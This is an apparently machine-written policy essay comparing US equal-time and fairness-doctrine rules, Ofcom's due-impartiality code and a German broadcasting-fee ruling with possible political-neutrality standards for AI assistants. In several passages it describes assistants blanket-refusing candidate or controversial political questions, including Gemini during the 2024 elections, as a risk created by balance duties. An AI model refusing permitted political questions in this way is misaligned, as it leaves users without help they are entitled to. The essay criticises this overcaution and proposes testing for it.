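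On November 25, in a separate dispute, Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the FCC's early reviews of the licences of ABC's eight stations, finding that ABC was likely to prove the reviews were retaliation for its speech. The FCC had ordered the stations in April to apply early for renewal. In *Defendants’ Combined Motion to Dismiss, Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2026), it said the order arose from an investigation into discrimination at Disney. Terence (2026), in *Disney scores a court victory over the FCC in 1st Amendment lawsuit*, notes that AliKhan cited the inquiry into *The View* but declined to bar the FCC from threatening ABC with sanctions over content. The FCC plans to appeal. The ruling doesn't settle whether *The View* is exempt or whether Section 315 is constitutional.

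In the meantime, viewers saw fewer candidates. *The View* began cutting its candidate bookings in February (Tani, 2026, *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*) and stopped hosting candidates altogether in the months before the election (NPR, 2026, *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump*). ABC's late-night host Jimmy Kimmel put his own Talarico interview on YouTube. A developer under a similar duty would likewise have an incentive to refuse all questions about candidates, because refusing is the easiest way to treat them equally.

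### Which candidates count

Section 315 covers every legally qualified candidate for an office, however few supporters they have. Debate organisers can be more selective, and courts have had to decide how.

In 1992, a state-owned broadcaster in Arkansas invited the Republican and Democratic candidates for a US House seat to a debate, but not Ralph Forbes, an independent who had qualified for the ballot. The Supreme Court ruled against Forbes by six votes to three in *Arkansas Educational Television Commission v. Forbes* (1998), holding that a public broadcaster may exclude a candidate from a debate if the decision is reasonable and does not depend on the candidate's views. The broadcaster met that test because it had excluded Forbes for lacking public support. The majority also worried that a duty to invite every candidate would lead to fewer debates, noting that a Nebraska broadcaster had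 cancelled one after Forbes won in a lower court.

Justice John Paul Stevens dissented because the broadcaster's staff had no written criteria and had made the decision as they went along. Forbes had won nearly 47% of the vote in a statewide Republican primary two years earlier, so it was not obvious that he lacked support. The Republican won the House race by about three percentage points, so even a modest vote for Forbes could have affected the result. Stevens argued that officials have too much freedom to choose among candidates when no criteria are fixed in advance.

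Federal election rules address part of this objection. Organisations that stage debates for federal office must choose participants by pre-established objective criteria, and in a general election party nomination cannot be the only criterion. The Commission on Presidential Debates required candidates to average 15% in national polls. Critics argued that this threshold excluded everyone except the two main parties' candidates, since candidates need publicity to rise in the polls. But candidates could learn the rule beforehand and check whether the organisers had followed it.

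An assistant asked about California's 61 candidates for governor also needs a criterion. It could list every candidate on the ballot, or describe those above a published polling threshold and link to the rest. Either would be better than leaving the selection to the model in each conversation, because one voter might then hear about six candidates and another about three.

Limiting how many parties a voting-advice tool compares at once can raise a question of fairness. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education, asks users for their opinions on political statements and shows how closely parties agree with them. In the 2019 European election, 41 parties stood in Germany, but users could compare their answers with only eight at a time. The small party Volt sued, and an administrative court in Cologne found that the limit disadvantaged lesser-known parties and breached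 their constitutional right to equal opportunity. The agency took the tool offline, then settled with Volt within days and agreed to let users of future versions compare their answers with all the parties at once.

The Wahl-O-Mat let each user pick the eight parties, and the court still objected. Chatbots usually make that choice for the user. The Dutch chatbots that rarely ranked some parties first narrowed the field much further. A private developer doesn't owe parties the same constitutional duty that a German public agency does, but its assistant could still compare the user's views with every party on the ballot before deciding how many to show, and offer the full ranking to anyone who asked.

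### What carries over to an assistant

Section 315 lets candidates address an audience in their own words. A station that gives two candidates equal time complies even if both use it to mislead viewers. An assistant, however, usually describes candidates in its own words. Its answers resemble a newscast more than a candidate's use of a station, so if Congress extended Section 315 to assistants word for word, most answers would fall outside it.

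The rule fits best when a campaign is the operator. If a developer lets one candidate build a chatbot on its model, it gives that candidate a way to reach voters, much as a station does when it sells airtime. The developer could offer rivals the same model at the same price with the same restrictions. The chatbot wouldn't have to be neutral. A developer that bans campaign chatbots also satisfies the rule if it enforces the ban against every campaign.

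For ordinary answers, each part of Section 315 needs some adaptation.

| Part of the rule | For a broadcaster | Nearest equivalent for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Anyone legally qualified for the office | Everyone on the official ballot, or everyone who meets a published criterion |
| Use | The candidate's own voice or picture | A statement supplied by the candidate |
| Request | A rival asks within seven days | The developer tests answers itself, because rivals cannot see private conversations |
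| Equal opportunities | Comparable time and placement | The same willingness to help, effort and standards of evidence |
| No censorship | The station airs the candidate's words uncut | The assistant quotes the statement in full and corrects errors separately |
| News exemption | Editors choose guests for newsworthiness | The assistant chooses facts by criteria fixed beforehand |

The request step is the hardest part of the rule to apply to an assistant. Crockett could learn of a broadcast with Talarico and request time, but nobody outside a conversation knows what an assistant told a voter. The developer would have to look for unequal treatment without waiting for a request, or let outsiders look for it.

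The news exemption should change too, so that it depends on how the assistant behaves rather than on motive. The FCC's test depends on the producers' motives, and the fight over *The View* shows how easily people who dislike a programme can find a partisan motive in it. Motive would be even harder to establish for an assistant, because its slant may be accidental.

### Swapping the candidates' names

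The nearest behavioural equivalent of equal opportunities is a name-swap rule. If two requests differ only in which candidate they name, the assistant should treat them the same way. Alexa's answers about Harris and Trump broke this rule.

Deciding what "the same way" means is hard when the candidates have very different records. Suppose voters had sent these requests to an assistant in October 2024, once with Trump's name and once with Harris's.

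- "Write a speech asking people to vote for this candidate." The assistant should write both speeches with equal effort. The arguments will differ, because Trump had been president and Harris was vice-president.

- "Has this candidate been convicted of a crime?" A New York jury had convicted Trump of 34 felonies that May, while Harris had no convictions. The answers must differ to be true.

- "What are the main criticisms of this candidate?" The conviction belongs in the answer about Trump. The assistant shouldn't search for something equally damaging about Harris merely to even up the lists, because that would be false balance.

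- "Is this candidate qualified to be president?" The assistant has to choose criteria first. If it counts years in the White House, Trump does better. If it counts years in elected office, Harris does.

The speeches are easy to compare, since the assistant either writes both or doesn't. For the other three requests, comparing the text of the answers would penalise accurate answers. The rule has to apply to the standards behind them: which sources the assistant accepts, how serious a matter must be before the assistant mentions it, and whether it adds a warning. If the assistant mentions one candidate's conviction, it should do the same for any other candidate who has one.

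This version creates a loophole, however, because a developer accused of slant can nearly always find something in the candidates' records to explain why the answers differ. The choice of standards can also be slanted. An assistant that always mentions convictions and never mentions a candidate's age applies the same rule to everyone, but the rule may favour one side in a particular race. Debate organisers limit this problem by setting their criteria in advance. Before it knows who is running, a developer could likewise publish a list of what its assistant covers for every candidate.

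Invented candidates allow a stricter check. A tester might ask, "A senator convicted of bribery is seeking re-election. How much should voters care?" and describe the senator as a Republican in one version and a Democrat in the other. The records are identical, so only the party label can explain a consistent difference between the answers. Paired-prompt tests similarly send a model matching requests from opposite political sides. But an assistant could pass with invented senators and still treat real ones unequally, because its training data contain years of coverage of them. A developer would need both checks, requiring similar answers for the invented candidates and similar standards for the real ones.

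Little-known challengers would still do worse than under Section 315, because assistants rely on press coverage and incumbents usually get more of it. Under the equal-time rule, a challenger can claim as many minutes as the incumbent took, even with no press coverage. An assistant could come closer to equal time by offering a short statement from each candidate alongside its own description, with the same length limit for all. Some states already print such statements in their voter guides. The assistant would have to label each statement as the candidate's own words and correct false claims separately, and the corrections might well be longer for one candidate than for another.

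## Can an assistant be required to cover both sides of an issue, as US broadcasters once were?

A rule could require an assistant to give both sides of an issue, but the fairness doctrine, which US broadcasters followed until 1987, would need major changes first. The doctrine required a station to balance its programming as a whole, so a station could argue for gun control if it gave opponents a fair chance later. An assistant's user sees only their own conversation, so balance across all users' conversations would do little to show them both sides. Requiring balance within every answer would be much stricter than anything the FCC demanded. The FCC abandoned even its looser rule because it concluded that the rule was leading stations to avoid controversial issues.

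### Coverage and balance

The FCC's *Editorializing by Broadcast Licensees* (1949) gave every station two duties.

- Coverage: the station had to spend a reasonable share of its airtime on public issues that mattered to its community.
- Balance: the station had to give the public a reasonable opportunity to hear opposing positions on those issues.

To meet the balance duty, a station had to do more than let opponents reply on request. The FCC expected it to play a "conscious and positive role" in presenting opposing views, and not to "stack the cards" by choosing speakers who would favour one side. But opponents couldn't stop a programme by refusing to appear. If the station had made a reasonable effort to include them, it could go ahead and leave the invitation open.

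The fairness doctrine let stations decide which issues to cover, in what format, with which speakers, and how many shades of opinion to include. Unlike the equal-time rule, it did not require comparable time for each side. Commissioner E. M. Webster complained that stations would have to interpret "an involved academic legal treatise" to learn what they could do. Webster offered six plainer points, but conceded in the sixth that no mechanical test could ensure fairness.

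Stations could also take sides openly. The FCC had banned editorials in 1941, but it now reasoned that the public had "less to fear from the open partisan than from the covert propagandist". A station that broadcast its own opinion still had to air opposing views and could not suppress or distort the basic facts.

When someone complained, the FCC asked whether the station had made an honest and reasonable effort to cover both sides across its overall programming. An honest mistake was not a breach. But if a station had let only supporters of a bill speak about it, the FCC could find against the station. This is an attractive feature of the doctrine, because officials could check who had spoken without deciding whether the bill was any good.

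### What counts as a controversial issue?

The balance duty applied only to a "controversial issue of public importance", so someone had to decide what the issue was and whether it qualified.

A broadcast can take a side without making an argument, as cigarette advertisements did. In 1967, after a complaint from the lawyer John Banzhaf, the FCC ruled that stations carrying these advertisements had to give significant time to the case against smoking. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to the FCC, upheld the ruling in 1968. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, then wanted to answer advertisements for leaded petrol and cars that burned a lot of fuel. According to Revolutions in Communication's *Fairness Doctrine & the Equal Time Rule*, the FCC eventually reinterpreted the fairness doctrine so that commercial advertising created no right of reply.

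This kept the doctrine manageable, but it is hard to see why a cigarette advertisement counts as taking a side on health if a car advertisement doesn't count as taking one on pollution. Similarly, an assistant that gives someone a steak recipe is arguably taking a side on whether people should eat meat, but hardly anyone would want it to add a rebuttal.

In another case, the broadcaster and the FCC disagreed about which issue a programme had raised. In September 1972 NBC broadcast *Pensions: The Broken Promise*, a documentary about workers who had lost their pensions. One of them, Steven Duane, had worked for a supermarket chain for 17 years when it closed his warehouse, leaving him with no job and no pension rights. Accuracy in Media, a group that campaigned against what it considered biased news, complained that NBC had not shown a single satisfied pensioner. NBC replied that the programme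 was about some problems in some pension plans, and that nobody disputed those problems. The FCC decided that the programme had criticised the whole private pension system, and ordered NBC to present the other side.

NBC won on appeal in the D.C. Circuit's *National Broadcasting Company, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1974). The judges said that NBC was entitled to decide how to describe the programme, and that the FCC could overrule it only if no reasonable viewer would have described the programme the same way. They might well have accepted the FCC's reading, they said, if the choice had been the FCC's. The court vacated the decision in 1975, after new pension legislation had made the dispute moot. One judge also argued, in a dissenting statement, that the documentary did raise the wider issue.

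Neither approach is very satisfactory, because officials who define the issue are partly editing the programme, while a broadcaster can define it so narrowly that almost any one-sided programme passes. NBC's narrator had said at the end of the programme that many pension plans were good, which NBC could cite as balance and its critics could dismiss as a token line.

An issue can also be important without anyone raising it. In 1974 WHAR, a top-40 radio station in Clarksburg, West Virginia, refused to air an 11-minute tape by Patsy Mink, a member of Congress who was sponsoring a bill against strip mining. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1976) reported that the FCC found that the station had breached its coverage duty, which the agency had never enforced before. WHAR had produced no local programmes on strip mining and couldn't say for certain what else it had broadcast on the subject.

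WHAR's manager said that when the station surveyed residents about local problems, they mentioned roads, jobs, law enforcement and schools, but not strip mining. He also recalled asking someone in town what would happen if the station covered strip mining. The person answered, "You'd probably be run over by a truck", which he took as a joke. Residents may have left the issue out because they didn't care about it, or because it was too sensitive.

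### Why the FCC abandoned the doctrine

The FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985) argued that the duty to balance coverage of controversial issues was undermining the duty to cover them. The coverage duty was easy to meet, because stations could choose almost any issues they liked and the FCC presumed that they had complied. WHAR was the only station ever to lose a complaint about failing to cover an issue. But whenever a station aired a controversial issue, even one it had no duty to cover, it had to balance that coverage, and nearly all complaints were about balance. Each additional programme on a controversial issue therefore brought more risk, while leaving it out brought almost none, so a cautious station would air the minimum.

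A complaint could be expensive even if the station won. KREM-TV in Spokane spent at least $20,000 on lawyers defending its coverage of a bond issue for a world's fair, and its staff and managers spent about 480 hours on the case. The FCC took more than 20 months to clear the station. Spokane's three television stations together reported profits of about $494,000 in 1972. NBC spent roughly $100,000 defending the pensions documentary.

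Broadcasters also reported dropping programmes. A radio station in southern California cancelled a series on religious cults, and one in Pennsylvania cancelled a series on the Jewish organisation B'nai B'rith because it feared complaints from extremist groups. Campaigners sometimes used the doctrine as leverage. When stations offered an anti-nuclear coalition a talk show to present its views, the coalition insisted on running its own advertisements, threatened to challenge the stations' licences, and got the advertisements.

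Defenders replied that stations were exaggerating the danger. The FCC asked stations to respond to only a few complaints, and almost never took away a licence over fairness. Some stations also seemed to misunderstand the doctrine. One manager dropped a series of announcements about inflation because he thought he would have to air opposing ones. Defenders said ordinary news coverage would probably have been enough to meet the requirement. The FCC answered that the mere possibility of losing a licence inhibited stations, and that it had no reason to doubt the manager's account.

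The doctrine had supporters across the political spectrum. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader valued it as a way to publicise causes, and Accuracy in Media and the National Rifle Association supported it well into the 1980s. Victor Pickard, a media scholar quoted in Revolutions in Communication, argues that the doctrine made broadcasters more sensitive to bias and helped local communities hold them accountable.

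The FCC's evidence shows that the doctrine kept some programmes off the air, but not that it reduced coverage overall. Much of the evidence came from broadcasters and their trade association, who wanted the doctrine gone. The FCC also counted programmes that stations had dropped without subtracting those they aired only because of the doctrine, such as anti-smoking messages. In 1974 the FCC itself had found "no credible evidence" that its policies reduced coverage on balance.

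The FCC had other reasons too. The number of broadcast outlets had grown, which weakened the argument about scarce frequencies the Supreme Court accepted when it upheld the doctrine in 1969. The FCC also disliked judging programme content and worried that politicians in office could use the doctrine against their critics.

Even so, the FCC kept the doctrine in 1985 because it wasn't sure the law allowed it to do otherwise. A court ruled the next year that no statute required the doctrine, and the FCC dropped it in August 1987, in a case about WTVH, a Syracuse television station that had run advertisements calling a nuclear power plant a "sound investment for New York". In *Syracuse Peace Council v. Federal Communications Commission* (1989), the D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's decision as a reasonable policy judgment, without deciding whether the doctrine was constitutional. Judge Stephen Williams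 doubted that experience without the doctrine would end the argument, because "the same problems of measuring the immeasurable will remain".

Two narrower rules lasted until 2000. They gave a right of reply to people attacked on air and to candidates whom a station's editorials opposed. The FCC had deadlocked over repealing them in 1998. In *Joint Statement of Commissioners Powell and Furchtgott-Roth*, Powell and Furchtgott-Roth (1998) expressed annoyance at the deadlock.

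### The balance duty in public broadcasting

Congress wrote a stricter-sounding duty into the Public Broadcasting Act of 1967. The Act created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), a private non-profit that passed federal money to public stations and programme makers. It required the CPB to support programming with "strict adherence to objectivity and balance" in any programme or series of a controversial nature.

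Accuracy in Media tried to get the FCC to enforce this wording against two programmes distributed by the Public Broadcasting Service (PBS). In 1975 the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC had no power to do so, because the duty applied to the CPB and the same Act barred federal officials from supervising or controlling the CPB. Congress had meant to protect public broadcasting from political pressure, and had kept oversight for itself through its funding decisions. Public stations still had to follow the fairness doctrine, as other broadcasters did.

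The Act required objectivity and balance, but no regulator or court ever defined what a programme had to do to meet that requirement, so the main remedy was cutting funding. On May 1, 2025, President Trump ordered the CPB to stop funding PBS and National Public Radio (NPR), directly or through local stations. The order asserted that neither gave a fair, accurate or unbiased picture of current events, but it set no test for bias. It relied on the Act's general principle of impartiality and specifically cited the rule against supporting political parties. The CPB replied that it was not a federal agency and did not answer to the president.

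NPR and PBS sued, and in March 2026 Judge Randolph Moss ruled that the order was unlawful because it punished them for their viewpoints. But Congress had already withdrawn about $1.1 billion, two years of the CPB's funding, in July 2025, without having to show that any programme was unbalanced. The CPB began closing down the following month, and its board voted to dissolve it in January 2026.

A developer that promises "objectivity and balance" without a test could end up in a similar position. Anyone with power over the developer could declare the promise broken, and the developer would have no agreed standard to cite in its defense.

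### Balance for someone who sees one conversation

Suppose an assistant gave half its users the case for rent control and the other half the case against. Its output would be balanced overall, but no user would have heard both sides. A radio listener who heard one side could tune in again for the other. The FCC required stations to provide that opportunity, whether or not listeners used it.

The closest equivalent to the broadcasters' duty is for an assistant to give each side a fair opportunity within each conversation. A user who asks for the other side should get an answer of the same quality. The FCC expected stations to do more than wait for requests, so the assistant should also mention that another side exists when the user might not realise it. The table compares this approach with requiring every answer to be balanced.

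| Request | Balance in every answer | Fair opportunity in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| "Should my city adopt rent control?" | The case for and against | The case for and against |
| "Write an op-ed supporting rent control." | An op-ed with a rebuttal attached | The op-ed, and an equally good opposing one on request |
| "What problems has rent control caused?" | The problems and the benefits | The problems, with a note that supporters also claim benefits |
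| "When does the rent board meet?" | The date | The date |

Requiring an assistant to cover both sides in every answer would make requested advocacy nearly useless. The rule for US broadcasters let a station air an editorial without interrupting it to argue the other side, and a user who asks for an op-ed knows it will be one-sided.

The question about rent control's problems resembles the pensions case, except that the user chose the subject. NBC chose its own, so critics could suspect it of picking a narrow one to avoid the balance duty. The assistant therefore has a better reason to stick to the subject, and a sentence like the one NBC's narrator added would probably provide enough balance. However, the assistant shouldn't narrow a broad question itself. If someone asks how well rent control works, an answer about "some problems in some cities" would be slanted even if every statement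 in it were true.

The coverage duty changes more. A station had to raise important issues unprompted, but an assistant that brought up strip mining in a conversation about recipes would be annoying, and users could reasonably suspect an agenda. For an assistant, the duty would mostly mean answering political questions when users ask them. It would also affect how the assistant answers open questions such as "What are the main issues in my county's election?" An assistant that relied only on polls or local news could miss an issue like strip mining in Clarksburg, so it should also check what local officials are deciding and what residents have formally objected to.

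The FCC preferred openly partisan stations to covertly partisan ones, which is another reason to tell users about an operator's political instructions. But stations that editorialised also had to air opposing views, so an operator required only to disclose its instructions would be held to a weaker standard than those stations were.

The FCC never had to adapt the fairness doctrine to a service that answers each person separately. The closest case was teletext, which sent pages of text and graphics in an unused part of the television signal. The FCC decided not to apply the doctrine to teletext, according to a Justice Department brief from the litigation that followed.

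### Would an assistant avoid politics?

In one respect, an assistant under a balance duty would have less reason than a broadcast station to avoid politics. Airing a reply used up time the station could have sold, whereas an assistant can write the opposing case in seconds at almost no cost.

But the risk of complaints could be far greater. If the duty applied to every answer, a popular assistant could produce more possible violations in a day than a station did in a year. As with equal time, the developer would be safest having the assistant refuse to answer. Jayne (2018) predicts in *Fairness Doctrine 2.0* that any fairness doctrine for the internet would lead to suffocating litigation and discourage speech.

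Even without a duty to cover both sides, developers may have their assistants decline controversial questions. Google partly did this with Gemini during the 2024 elections, presumably to avoid bad publicity. A duty would add a legal reason to refuse, and users would lose help with the questions on which they most need to hear more than one side.

The obvious solution is to enforce the coverage duty as seriously as the balance duty, so that refusing is no longer the safe choice. The FCC rejected this for stations because it would have involved officials more in editorial decisions and given them more chances to abuse the doctrine. Enforcement could be less intrusive for an assistant, because a tester can send it a fixed list of political questions and count the refusals. Someone would still have to write the list, but most of it could come from questions users ask.

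Counting refusals would miss an assistant that answered every political question with two vague paragraphs, one for each side. The D.C. Circuit had a similar worry in the cigarette case, that guaranteeing balance might guarantee "no vigorous presentation" of an issue. Testers would also need to check whether each side's case was specific enough to be useful and whether its supporters would recognise it as their own.

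The way regulators handle complaints also affects how cautious a developer has to be. In 1976 a committee of the American Bar Association proposed that the FCC stop ruling on individual fairness complaints. The FCC would instead pass them to the station, and step in at licence renewal only if there was a "flagrant pattern" of violations. Kenneth Cox, a former FCC commissioner on the committee, objected that the FCC had tried reviewing complaints at renewal until the early 1960s, and that "it did not work". Cox also thought fears about the doctrine intimidating journalists were mostly imaginary.

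Reviewing patterns across many answers should work better for assistants than for broadcasters, because a tester can collect thousands of answers in a day, while the FCC could hardly watch years of programmes. Developers would then have less to fear from a single bad answer, but the review wouldn't help the person who received it. The FCC, by contrast, could order a station to broadcast the missing side, and at least some of the original audience would probably hear it.

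## What do European impartiality duties add to simple balance?

European impartiality duties add a judgement about how much weight each view deserves. British broadcasters must be impartial about politics, but they don't have to give every view equal time, so a news programme can report that humans are warming the planet without finding a guest to deny it. In Germany, a court can question the fee that funds public broadcasting if the broadcasters' combined output is badly unbalanced for years. Similarly, an AI assistant could state settled facts plainly, but someone would have to decide which facts are settled. Its developer could also check thousands of answers for a slant that isn't visible in any single one.

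### How Ofcom defines due impartiality

Ofcom, which regulates UK broadcasting, sets out a duty of "due impartiality" in its Broadcasting Code. *Section five* (2021) defines impartiality as "not favouring one side over another", and "due" as "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme". The impartiality required can also depend on the channel, the audience's expectations and how clearly the broadcaster signals its approach.

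The Code's demands vary with the subject and the type of station.

| What the station covers | What it must do | Where Ofcom looks |
|---|---|---|
| News | Report with due accuracy and due impartiality | The news itself, in whatever form |
| Political or industrial controversy, or current public policy | Preserve due impartiality | One programme, or a series taken as a whole |
| Major matters of this kind | Include a wide range of significant views, with due weight | Each programme, or clearly linked and timely programmes |
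| Controversy and policy on local radio | Avoid undue prominence for particular people's views | All the station's output on the issue over an appropriate period |

Ofcom counts an issue as controversial if politicians, industry or the media are debating it, or if it is a matter of current public policy. The FCC struggled to say which issues triggered the fairness doctrine. Ofcom's test is easier to apply because anyone can see whether politicians are debating an issue, but it also lets politicians make an issue controversial by starting an argument about it.

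A broadcaster can spread balance over several programmes only if it links them editorially, aims them at a similar audience and shows them within an appropriate period. It should normally tell viewers about the link. The US fairness doctrine was looser because it let a station air the opposing view almost anywhere in its schedule.

Ofcom is also stricter about the broadcaster's own opinions. US stations could air editorials, but a UK broadcaster must keep its own views on political controversy and current policy out of its programmes. But presenters outside the news can give their opinions if the programme or series adequately represents other views. Broadcasters must identify a "personal view" programme as one at the start.

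It's unclear whether an assistant is more like the broadcaster or the presenter. Anthropic's default is that Claude doesn't volunteer political opinions, which is closer to the rule for broadcasters. OpenAI's example of an operator whose assistant opposes affirmative action is more like a personal view programme, except that Ofcom requires those programmes to be labelled.

### False balance and the BBC's climate coverage

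A programme can create false balance by treating its guests equally. If it gives a climate scientist and a climate sceptic five minutes each, viewers may conclude that experts are evenly split. In a 2016 experiment by the psychologist Derek Koehler, people who read one comment from each side perceived less agreement among experts, even though they also saw how many experts held each view.

For years, the BBC gave too much attention to marginal opinions in its science coverage. The geneticist Steve Jones criticised it for this in a 2011 review for the BBC Trust, then its governing body. In February 2014, Radio 4's *Today* programme had Nigel Lawson, a former Conservative chancellor who had founded a climate-sceptic think tank, debate the climate scientist Brian Hoskins. The BBC's complaints unit later upheld a complaint about the item.

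*Today* interviewed Lawson again in August 2017, in response to Al Gore's new climate film. Lawson claimed that, according to official figures, the average world temperature had fallen slightly over the previous ten years. The claim was false, and the interviewer didn't challenge it. In April 2018 Ofcom found that the BBC had breached Ofcom's rule on news.

Ofcom based its decision on due accuracy rather than due impartiality. The programme had presented both sides by also interviewing Gore, but interviewing a second guest doesn't correct a false statement by the first.

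In September 2018 Fran Unsworth, the BBC's director of news, sent staff a briefing admitting that the BBC got climate coverage wrong too often. According to the briefing, journalists did not need to include outright deniers to be impartial, just as they wouldn't invite someone to deny the result of a football match. Sceptics could still take part in debates about how fast the climate would change or what governments should do.

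Ofcom had made a similar distinction in 2008, when it ruled on *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a Channel 4 documentary from the previous year. It decided that the human role in global warming was settled before the broadcast and so was no longer a matter of political controversy. The special impartiality rules therefore didn't apply to most of the film, but they did apply to the last part, about policy towards developing countries, and Channel 4 had broken them there.

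Oddly, Channel 4 had no impartiality duty to include scientists who accepted the science, because it was settled. The rule on due accuracy applies only to news. A specification that copied these rules would also need to require accuracy in every answer. Otherwise, an assistant could deny a settled fact without having to mention the other side.

Reporting a consensus also carries a risk. The BBC's *Impartiality*, a chapter of its editorial guidelines, covers consensus under its own heading, and earlier editions warned journalists not to treat received wisdom as self-evident. That warning seems sensible for a political consensus, such as agreement between the main parties on a war, but it is less useful for a temperature record.

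### How much coverage each party gets

During elections, "due" weight depends partly on voter support. Under Ofcom's *Section six* (2024), broadcasters must consider evidence of each party's "past electoral support and/or current support". They must also consider giving appropriate coverage to parties and independents with significant views, which leaves some room for newcomers.

Ofcom publishes a digest of election results and polls to help broadcasters. It updated the digest before the May 2026 elections, according to RadioToday's *Ofcom updates election guidance for UK broadcasters*. In a 2017 statement on its election rules, Ofcom put more weight on past results than on polls.

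Past election results are hard to dispute, but they go out of date. Reform UK, Nigel Farage's party, won about 14% of the vote at the 2024 general election and later led the national polls. A broadcaster that relied on the 2024 result would have given the party too little coverage, while one that followed the polls would have had to decide how long a lead must last before it affects coverage.

Polls can also mislead. Before Germany's federal election in February 2025, the public broadcaster ARD left a new party, the BSW, out of one of its election programmes. According to the legal bulletin IRIS, the courts allowed this because of the party's position in the polls and because ARD had given it enough airtime elsewhere. The BSW then missed the threshold for seats by fewer than 10,000 votes. Die Linke, which had polled similarly, won almost 9% of the vote.

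Ofcom's rules for reports on a single constituency combine equal and weighted treatment. If one candidate takes part, the broadcaster must offer the same opportunity to rivals with significant past or current support, though the report can go ahead if they refuse. It must also list every candidate and their party. An assistant could treat California's 61 candidates for governor the same way, but past support would be of little use in a primary with many first-time candidates, so the developer would need another measure.

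Another of Ofcom's rules would be a poor fit for an AI assistant. Broadcasters must stop discussing election issues when the polls open, but some voters will be asking an assistant about their ballot then.

### Politicians as presenters

The Code bars politicians from acting as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters in news programmes unless, exceptionally, there is an editorial justification. During an election period, candidates can't present programmes of any kind.

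GB News, a channel launched in 2021, hires prominent politicians to host current affairs shows. In March 2024 Ofcom ruled against several of its programmes. Two were May and June 2023 episodes of a show hosted by Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP, as Mishcon de Reya's *High Court quashes Ofcom's decisions against GB News* (2025) explains. In one, Rees-Mogg covered the breaking news of a civil verdict against Donald Trump. Ofcom treated the show as a news programme during that coverage, although it was otherwise current affairs.

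In February 2025, the High Court rejected this reasoning in *GB News -v- Ofcom* (2025). Mrs Justice Collins Rice held that a programme could not legally be news and current affairs at the same time, and that the ban on politicians covered only news programmes. If a politician presents news in another kind of programme, Ofcom has to apply the general rule on news and consider the full context. The judge quashed both decisions. Ofcom (2025) then withdrew three more breach decisions against the channel. It also dropped cases about politicians on other stations, including Labour's David Lammy on LBC, according to its *Broadcast and On Demand Bulletin* (2025).

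Ofcom proposed to extend the ban to news in any type of programme, but that October it abandoned the idea. Most broadcasters wanted to keep the existing wording, and many respondents feared that the change would in practice stop politicians from presenting at all. Ofcom (2025) revised its guidance instead. If an MP presents news outside a news programme, Ofcom will probably treat the MP's status as relevant to impartiality, along with the subject and the MP's position on it. This still applies as of December 2026.

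An MP reading out the same story can therefore be subject to a ban in one programme and a contextual test in another. Such a distinction would be even harder to apply to an AI assistant, which may report an event, explain it and argue about it in a single answer.

GB News lost a second case, *GB News -v- OFCOM* (2026), in the High Court on December 4, 2026. The case concerned a live programme from February 2024 in which a studio audience questioned Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. Ofcom had found that Sunak got a "mostly uncontested platform" and fined the channel £100,000. GB News replied that the programme was meant to be the first in a series with different party leaders, but that Labour had put its participation on hold after Ofcom announced an investigation.

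The same judge ruled that GB News should have arranged another way to comply. "There was no plan B," she said (RadioToday, *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine*, 2026). She dismissed the challenge to the breach decision and refused permission to challenge the fine (Crane, *Anya Proops KC, Christopher Knight KC, David Glen and Raphael Hogarth*, 2026). GB News is considering an appeal.

The FCC would probably have been more forgiving, because the fairness doctrine required only a reasonable effort to include opponents. The British judge instead looked at what viewers had received. That is the better test for an assistant, because a one-sided answer isn't excused by a follow-up question that the user never asked.

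### Complaints of uneven enforcement

Many critics think Ofcom is too lenient with GB News. Chris Banatvala, who wrote the Broadcasting Code as Ofcom's founding director of standards, accuses the regulator of using a false distinction between news and current affairs to let partisan politicians present what are effectively news shows (Mortimer, 2026, *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News*). Banatvala and Stewart Purvis, a former Ofcom executive, examined a week of the channel's evening programmes and found that 39 of the 42 subjects covered were news events of the day.

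*Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality* (Barnett, 2026) describes the distinction as Ofcom's invention, with no basis in law. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 judgment, which depends on the distinction. But Barnett, who advises Parliament on broadcasting, is right that current affairs programmes still have to be impartial about political controversy. The ruling removed a ban on certain presenters but left the wider duty in place.

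The UK is also unusual in allowing politicians to present programmes at all. Barnett cites a study by the think tank Demos, with evidence from 37 media regulators, that found other examples of serving politicians presenting news or current affairs only in Iceland and Malta. According to a critical article in The New World, Farage declared £585,000 in fees from GB News from July 2024, when he became an MP, to December 2025.

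Ofcom answers that it must also protect freedom of expression, and that it has acted against current affairs programmes several times. Its new chair, Ian Cheshire, gave a weaker defence in October 2026. When an MP mentioned Purvis's criticism, Cheshire encouraged him and the journalist Alan Rusbridger to set up "a left-wing version of GB News". This amounts to what Fisher and colleagues call neutrality through diversity, in which differently slanted sources balance one another, but the Code requires impartiality from each service. Ministers say they are considering options, but have not yet changed the law.

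The BBC has faced the opposite accusation, of bias against the right. In October 2024 its *Panorama* programme joined two passages of Trump's speech of January 6, 2021, delivered more than 50 minutes apart, so that he seemed to urge supporters to march to the Capitol with him and fight. The edit became a scandal in November 2025, after *The Daily Telegraph* published a leaked memo by Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC on editorial standards. The director-general, Tim Davie, and the head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned. The BBC apologised for the edit but denied defaming Trump, who sued it in Florida that December for up to $10 billion.

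The Code's rule against misrepresenting views and facts applies to the edit, which more airtime for Trump's supporters would not have fixed. An assistant can easily break the same rule when it condenses a long speech into two quotations.

### The German test

In Germany almost every household pays €18.36 a month for public broadcasting. A woman in Bavaria refused to pay, arguing that the broadcasters lacked diversity and balance and served those in power. The Bavarian court held that the fee was for the opportunity to use the service, so the court had no reason to examine the programmes.

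On October 15, 2025, the Federal Administrative Court partly disagreed. Individual households still can't withhold the fee over objections to the programmes. But under a four-part test, the fee itself would become unconstitutional if the broadcasters' overall output "grossly failed" to provide diverse and balanced content over a prolonged period (Meese, 2025, *Broadcasting fee only considered unconstitutional in case of gross failure*).

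- Output: the court considers everything the public broadcasters offer on radio, television and online, taken together.
- Period: it considers at least two years.
- Severity: the deficits must be evident and regular, and the programmes' quality grossly out of proportion to the fee.
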